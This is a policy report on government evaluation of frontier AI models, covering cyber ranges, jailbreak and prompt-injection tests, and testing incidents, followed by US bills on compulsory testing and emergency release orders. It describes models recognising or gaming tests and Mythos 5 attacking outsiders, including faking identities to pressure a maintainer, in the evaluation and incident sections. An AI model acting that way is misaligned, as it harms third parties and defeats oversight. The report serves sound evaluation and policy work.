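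Trump compared the accord to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He also called the accord morally binding. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. The December deadlines make some failures easy to spot, such as a company not having an auditor by December 31, but they do not commit anyone to publishing the auditor's findings.

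## What the tests measure and how far they can be trusted

Government testers mainly check five things about a frontier model: whether it can attack computer networks, whether it can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, how easily people can get past its safeguards, whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and whether it stays within the limits of its task. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, and from reports that CAISSI published under its earlier name, CAISI.

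### Simulated networks

The simplest cyber evaluation is a capture-the-flag puzzle, in which a model must break into a program or machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the data or does not. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems, and that they represent defensive monitoring poorly.

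AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. The testers give the model a goal and a budget of time or tokens. The model has to plan an attack, link many steps and recover when something fails, and the testers record how far it gets. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to CAISI (2026). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

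A newer version of the same model then succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That is double the earlier rate, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had solved it.

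AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders of The Last Ones planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stressed that Zero Energy has no such route, so the models had to find weaknesses that its builders had not planted.

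OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the task in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated fault cut the twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) described several limits on what can be concluded from this. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test network had automated security controls but no staff watching it, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice or keep its access on a live network. The test network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no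 passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

The results show that a model without safeguards, starting from a foothold, can take over a well-secured but unwatched network of modest size for a few hundred dollars. AISI also thinks they support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating by devising and carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The setup error makes it slightly uncertain whether the models met this standard, because an attack that starts inside the network is arguably not end-to-end. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

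Another evaluator, the private security firm Irregular, had reached a more reassuring view of GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could endanger real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both evaluators' findings may be correct, since they tested different targets and there is no agreed definition of "hardened". An official who had read only one of them would have thought the question more settled than it was.

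### Benchmarks and the Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public work compares Chinese models with American ones. In April 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks in five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores it borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

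p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The DeepSeek model's ability was close to GPT-5's, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI put the DeepSeek model eight months behind the frontier.

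DeepSeek's own figures placed the model level with American models only about two months old. There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were private, so a developer could not have trained a model on the answers to those. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. But a single lag in months hides differences between subject areas. The DeepSeek model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved an estimated 32% of the cyber tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The cyber score is more relevant to a government worried about hacking.

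The lag was shorter for the next leading Chinese model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the open-weight model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall ability and one from February in cyber ability.

In July CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. One benchmark used 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and scored how far a model got in exploiting them, from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the last stage, which the best American models reached on about 20 of the flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

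Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. For an attacker who can keep trying, that success matters more than the average. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts on a real network might alert someone, but The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

CAISI also tests Chinese models for political bias. It found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

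The results can also serve a political purpose. Trump's AI Action Plan instructed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the September 2025 report on DeepSeek to declare that "American AI dominates". This political use makes CAISI's practice of choosing its benchmarks in advance more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the measurements.

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

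Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes. In the cheaper method, specialists write questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. Testers mark the model's answers and compare them with those of trained scientists. This shows what the model knows, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge. General science benchmarks, like those CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, are even less direct because they contain ordinary olympiad and graduate-level problems.

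A more informative method is a controlled trial. Testers randomly assign people with little training to two groups and set everyone a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for a harmful one. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. The score, usually called uplift, is the difference between the groups' success rates.

Such trials need many people. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +31, so the result is consistent with both no help and a very large amount of help. Recruiting and supervising even these 80 people takes time, which is a problem if testers have only a few weeks with the model. Even a clear positive result would cover only part of the work, since a real attacker would also need materials, equipment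 and a way to avoid the police.

### Safeguards and planted instructions

To test safeguards, evaluators give a model requests it should refuse, apply jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a refusal), and count how often it complies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that, under one common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The choice of questions can't easily explain a difference this large. Even a good score gives limited assurance for an open-weight model, though, because users can remove the safeguards.

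Developers publish similar figures for their own models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once in nearly 60% of cases. The actual figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also watches accounts for suspicious behaviour and restricts users it considers risky. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks that worked in the past. This catches old weaknesses that return, but it cannot reveal a technique that nobody has yet tried.

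A related test covers agents, which are models that act through software such as email or a web browser. Evaluators give an agent an ordinary job and hide a malicious instruction in something it has to read. The score is the share of runs in which the agent follows that instruction. NIST reported that agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details.

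This result is relevant to a bank or utility that wants an agent to read messages from outsiders, but a buyer would also need the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean rates of 1% and 12%, or of 5% and 60%, and in the second case even the safer model would be too risky for many jobs.

### The model's own conduct

The tests so far mostly measure what a person could do with a model or to it. Another kind measures whether a model oversteps its instructions without anyone trying to make it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight models behaved in 100 simulated scenarios at AISI. In each, the model received a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, while another AI model simulated the surroundings. The researchers recorded how far the model went toward attacking an unrelated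 outsider, in five stages from investigating the outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Developer | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason the model gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
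| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters most for the two models that scored zero. Opus 5.5 usually wrote in its reasoning that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 usually wrote that an attack would not work, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. The researchers call these reasons only indicative, because models often gave a mixture of them.

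Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for testing it, though it would be much cheaper. The same researchers replayed a July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. They edited the notes the model was working from to add as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tested in the replay also sometimes attacked after acknowledging the harm.

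### What a clean result proves

Sometimes a model passes every trial, and it is easy to read too much into this. Suppose that it fails in a share p of all uses. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

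| Trials without a failure | Upper limit of the failure rate | Failures a day at one million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | up to 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | up to 1 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the model might still fail as often as once in every hundred uses. At a million uses a day, that would be 10,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. With one failure among the 300, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

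The same reasoning applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, so the approximate upper limit on its failure rate is 3/12, or 25%. The approximation is rough for so few trials, and the exact limit is 22%. The model's true success rate on that network could therefore be as low as 78%, which would still concern a defender.

The calculation also rests on the generous assumptions that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If a tester writes 30 questions and asks each one in ten different wordings, the 300 trials may provide little more information than 30 would. In real use, a bank's customers will ask about things that no tester thought of. A determined attacker will look for the rare input that makes a model fail, so a low average failure rate is much weaker evidence of safety against attack than it seems.

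Government tests also reveal little about how reliable a model would be in a control room or a bank. Cooling Tower tests whether a model can attack an industrial control system, but not whether it could help to run one, and a model that refuses every dangerous request may still miscalculate a customer's loan repayments. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by the UK's science department (DSIT) and its cyber security centre (NCSC), acknowledges that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use. Operators therefore have to check reliability in their own acceptance tests.

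### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it recognises that its conduct is being tested. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct in 45% of its answers. Later Anthropic models were much more aware of the test's purpose and attacked far less.

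The newer models' results may have improved because Anthropic trained them to behave better, or because they became better at noticing when someone is checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit better training, and the published rates fit both explanations.

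A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse than it would in reality, because it expects no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 32% attack rate might therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay of the July test because they could not trust the results.

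They still recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. The attacks in the 100 scenarios broke the models' instructions whether or not anyone in them was real. More importantly, some models say they are in a simulation when they are not, as Mythos 5 had done in July. A model that misbehaves whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it is often wrong about that.

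This makes bad results more informative than good ones. A model that attacks during a test has shown that it can attack and sometimes will, whereas one that behaves well may have recognised the test. Evaluators can look for signs that it did in the reasoning a model writes as it works, but that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. They can also make simulations more realistic, which AISI is trying to do. The most convincing check would be monitoring the model's behaviour in ordinary use after release, but any harm it caused then would be real.

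### Low scores, changed models and short deadlines

Ability tests are more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. A model's score depends on how much time it has, which tools it can use and how well the testers instruct it. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and described its results for the Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling". A refusal can also look like inability, which is why the joint Kimi K3 evaluation tested the American models with their safeguards disabled. In principle, a model that recognised an ability test could underperform on purpose.

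Testers can reduce this error by giving models large budgets and trying several approaches. Officials can also leave a margin by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, but the margin has to be wide when abilities are rising quickly. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did. Now that two models solve it every time, testers can no longer use the range to tell which of two stronger models is more capable, except by comparing their speed and cost. AISI will need a harder range, and Zero Energy took five months to build.

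Results also go out of date when developers change their models. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, and OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards. Because AISI had switched the cyber safeguards off, its finding about the model's ability probably still holds, but it provides no evidence about how well the public version's protections work. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, the underlying ability seems to have grown between tests of the earlier and newer versions. A regulator could ask for a new test after any substantial retraining, though it would have to define "substantial".

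The four days in November gave AISI time for a lot of automated testing. It must have run several tests at once, because twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours would not fit into four days one after another. It could not have conducted a trial with human volunteers in that time, or designed a new test in response to a surprising result. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due to become public. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. CAISI did not finish assessing GLM-5.2 until 22 days after anyone could download it.

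The 30 days in Trump's June order would give testers more time than AISI had in November. But a longer window also delays useful products and keeps a dangerous model for longer on computers that thieves might break into.

### When a test harms outsiders

Testing can itself put people at risk. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. As was then normal, it had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the models connected to the internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

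Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was avoided only because people were vigilant.

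AISI wrote that the overwhelming majority of the runs went as intended, which is true of the 122 runs taken together. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

Mistakes by the testers contributed. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. This does not fully explain its behaviour, since it behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour.

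AISI had meant to provide internet access, but in other cases the testers believed they had shut it off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described three break-ins by Claude models that the company had disclosed in July, and a fourth that it found later. An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reported a similar case at Irregular on 29 July, when a misconfigured test let OpenAI's models reach the internet and exploit a real website.

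Testing is still worthwhile despite these incidents, because the models might have done the same things later with nobody watching. But several of the incidents came from ordinary configuration errors at organisations that specialise in this work, and less experienced testers would probably make more. AISI (2026) has since argued that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It has promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that the intended solution works. When it ran Zero Energy in November, it kept internet access off throughout, but a setup error gave the models more internal access than planned. A law that requires testing models without their safeguards would therefore also need to set security standards for the testers.

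## Bills that would make testing compulsory and let government block a release

No federal law requires a developer to have a model checked for dangerous abilities before release. Members of both parties have introduced bills to change this, and outside groups are still drafting their own. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a draft bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys an advanced model, and would ban the most dangerous models.

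The proposals differ most in what happens after a bad test result. Some would have officials advise the developer but leave the decision to release with the company, while others would let an official block the release. In June 2026 the government got two models taken off the market without any such law, using powers Congress had granted for other purposes.

### The export restriction of June 2026

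On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It applies to a single company, whereas most export controls appear in public lists that apply to everyone. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

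The department acted after a report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The bypass might have let someone use the models to find undiscovered software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The letter concerned foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone worldwide. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the letter expressly covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of everyone with access, including its business customers' employees. It cited the difficulty of doing this at short notice as the reason for the shutdown.

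The department lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June, in a second letter, it allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June it removed the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to widen access to Mythos 5 through Glasswing, its programme for selected users. The restriction had lasted 18 days. Mills attributes the reversal to safeguards the two sides negotiated, but does not describe them.

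The episode shows that officials can already remove a model from the market quickly, and can relent quickly, and that developers have little protection. Anthropic had no hearing before the letter took effect, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticised the use of legally doubtful powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and wanted Congress to fix the problem as soon as possible.

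Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats also complained in August, asking the administration to explain its unpredictable treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for judging security risks (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). So one motive for legislation is to limit a power the government is already using. Such a limit may appeal to developers who would otherwise oppose a new regulator.

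### Three bills on the same questions

Three bills show the main options for who would do the testing. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would assign it to the Energy Department, Senator Warner's would assign it to the NSA, and the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on private verifiers. The table uses the July 2026 versions of the last two.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act |
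|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, for the largest developers only |
| When | Before release, with no fixed period | Access at least 21 days before release | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Against what standard | No pass mark | A board at NIST defines dangerous abilities, but sets no pass mark | The model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
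| Can a bad result stop the release? | No | No | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary sees an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Appeal | No special procedure | Developer can contest registration and has 7 days to correct a violation | Hearing in the department, then federal court |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day for not taking part | At least $100,000 a day for not giving access | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
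| Start | Programme set up within 90 days of enactment | Board and registry set up within 90 days | Emergency orders at once, verification probably more than a year later |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires developers to take part in testing, but not to pass the tests. A developer must hand over whatever the Energy Secretary requests, which can include the model's code, weights and training data, and may not release the model until it has complied. The department's testers must attack the model's safeguards with at least the skill expected of real attackers. They then send the developer a formal report on the risks, and the department develops recommendations for containing them. A developer that has complied could release the model without following those recommendations.

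The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The Energy Department would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, in case AI far beyond human ability seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear whether a developer could release a model while the department was still examining it.

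Warner's bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is more precise about access. It would require the developer to give the NSA the weights and all the software needed to run the model, so testers would not depend on an interface the company controls. The NSA would then issue security guidance, which the developer could ignore. In September Warner introduced another bill that would lengthen the period from 21 days to 45.

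The July bill would also open a secure test-bed at the NSA to operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers. A water company, for example, could see how a new model affects its systems before criminals got the model. Neither of the other bills has an equivalent. The drafting still needs work, because the NSA is supposed to draw on computing resources provided under Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has revoked.

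Under the penalty clause, a developer that breaks the access rule is fined for every day its model is on the market without the NSA's guidance, but the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to write that guidance. A company that handed over its model three days late might keep paying because the agency was slow. It could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model within seven days of a warning and giving the NSA access, but the developer of an open-weight model could not withdraw weights it had already released.

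A third proposal, the American AI Security Act, also relies on the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 18 September. Mills reports that developers would have to give the NSA full access to a model before release, so the agency could evaluate whether the model might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

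### The choice of tester and the size of the fines

The NSA knows more about attacking computer networks than almost anyone, which is a good reason to involve it. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it could use a model that finds unknown flaws in its own operations. If it received every such model weeks before release, it might be tempted to keep some of the flaws it found secret. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and knows weapons well, but cyber testing is a smaller part of its work.

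Private verifiers avoid some of these conflicts but create others, because the company being examined pays them. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act addresses this through licensing. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report problems that an ordinary consultant might play down. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main incentive to be careful would be the fear of losing their licence.

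The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questioned whether a private market for assessment is worth building. Commenting on another framework that also assumed private assessors would appear, it pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories and argued that government assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale. The argument is persuasive if the government funds the work, but the Commerce Department's testing centre could not follow five large companies closely on its $10 million a year.

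The fines also differ in how much they might deter a company. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, takes in about $4.6 million a day. Warner's minimum fine would be about 2% of that, and the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum about 22%. Both fines could be higher, but a company racing a competitor might treat Warner's minimum as a cost of launching early. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is more than twice the company's daily revenue, and executives who deliberately defied an order could go to prison.

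Only the FRONTIER Act has something like a pass mark, and it would be hard to apply. Protection is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $500 billion catastrophe. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, an expected loss of $5 billion, but fails if the chance is 5%, an expected loss of $25 billion. No present test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

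### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as a present or impending catastrophic risk. The catastrophe must still meet the bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage. This power is separate from the bill's system of verifiers and applies to every developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

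In the first of two stages, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order, which is not a demanding test.

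While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time based on the facts at that time. Final orders are public, apart from redactions, and Congress receives a copy of every order within three days.

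A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must hear the case quickly. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because he or she assesses the danger differently.

This protection has a gap, because courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order exists, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who issued a provisional order and then let it lapse could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without defending the decision in an ordinary lawsuit. The bill forbids a second provisional order on materially the same facts, but 45 days is still two and a half times as long as the June export restriction lasted.

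An order would also cover versions of the model that the developer fine-tunes, and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not change a few weights and release the result under a new name. The order would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded an open-weight model and was acting alone.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer in the top tier plans to release a model on 1 June, when the duties in all three bills are in force. In May, testers find that the model, with its safeguards off, can take over a well-defended simulated company network for about $200. They also find a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards in the customer version.

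Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department's testers would find the jailbreak and send the developer a report describing it and suggesting protections. A careful company would delay the launch to fix the problem, but a company could launch on 1 June anyway without penalty, because it had handed over everything the department requested. Congress might later read about the result in the department's annual plan.

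Under Warner's July bill, the NSA receives the weights by 11 May. The NSA advises the developer to close the jailbreak. An electricity company that uses the test-bed discovers that the model can get into its billing system. The developer can still launch on 1 June, but by then the electricity company has had up to three weeks to repair its system, and the repair would protect it even if the developer left the jailbreak open.

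The FRONTIER Act doesn't require any government agency to test a model, so it falls to the developer's own staff or its verifier to find safety problems. If the verifier considers the protections inadequate but sees no imminent catastrophe, it recommends changes. The developer must reply within 14 days, and the verifier then says whether the reply is adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to respond, but none for rejecting the advice. The Commerce Department could make some corrections compulsory through regulations, but otherwise the launch goes ahead.

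If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. If, for example, the Secretary served a provisional order on 25 May and the developer asked for a hearing on 1 June, the Secretary would have until 1 July to decide. If the Secretary decided against the developer on that day, the provisional order would end on 8 July, so the Secretary would have to issue a final order by then. A final order issued on 7 July would keep the model off the market until 5 October, unless the Secretary withdrew or renewed it or a court set it aside.

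So the same finding could lead to advice, to advice plus repairs by likely victims, or to more than four months off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome depends heavily on how officials interpret "imminent". They could reasonably disagree about whether a model that could help criminals do $1 billion of damage is an imminent danger when nobody has yet misused that ability.

### Licensing and evaluators inside companies

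Under each of these bills, a model goes on sale unless somebody acts to prevent it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act instead uses licensing, which requires approval before sale. In the example above, the model would not be on sale on 1 June if the authority's staff had been too busy or too uncertain to approve it.

Licensing therefore protects the public better when the authority is slow, but it costs developers and their customers more. It also encourages officials to be too cautious, because they will probably face an inquiry if they approve a model that later causes harm, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a safe model waits six months. With an emergency power, the risk is instead that officials fail to stop a harmful model, because they must gather evidence against a well-funded company and act before the launch, often knowing less about the model than the company does.

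One compromise, in a framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block one. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that how well such a requirement works depends on the agency's capacity to keep pace with every release. Congress could therefore weaken a strict requirement by refusing to fund the testers.

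Another draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. American bank supervisors similarly assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. On-site evaluators could see a model during training and notice if staff were using it internally before anyone had tested it. They would also learn which results had worried the company, which testers who receive a finished model might never hear about. But evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their view of what is safe. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk but make commercial secrets harder to protect.

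The revised version of the FRONTIER Act also includes both evaluations and a power to block releases. Its sponsors drew the July bill from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LawAI wrote that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws, and that Trahan cited the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities to explain her support.

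Other members of Congress have proposed stricter or different measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn had proposed compulsory outside audits and new liability rules.

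### Graded responses and the AI Kill Switch Act

The June restriction did more damage than its purpose required because Anthropic had no practical way to apply it only to foreigners. A law could let officials order narrower measures. For example, while a developer repairs a fault, they could require it to switch off one dangerous function or serve only customers whose identity it has checked.

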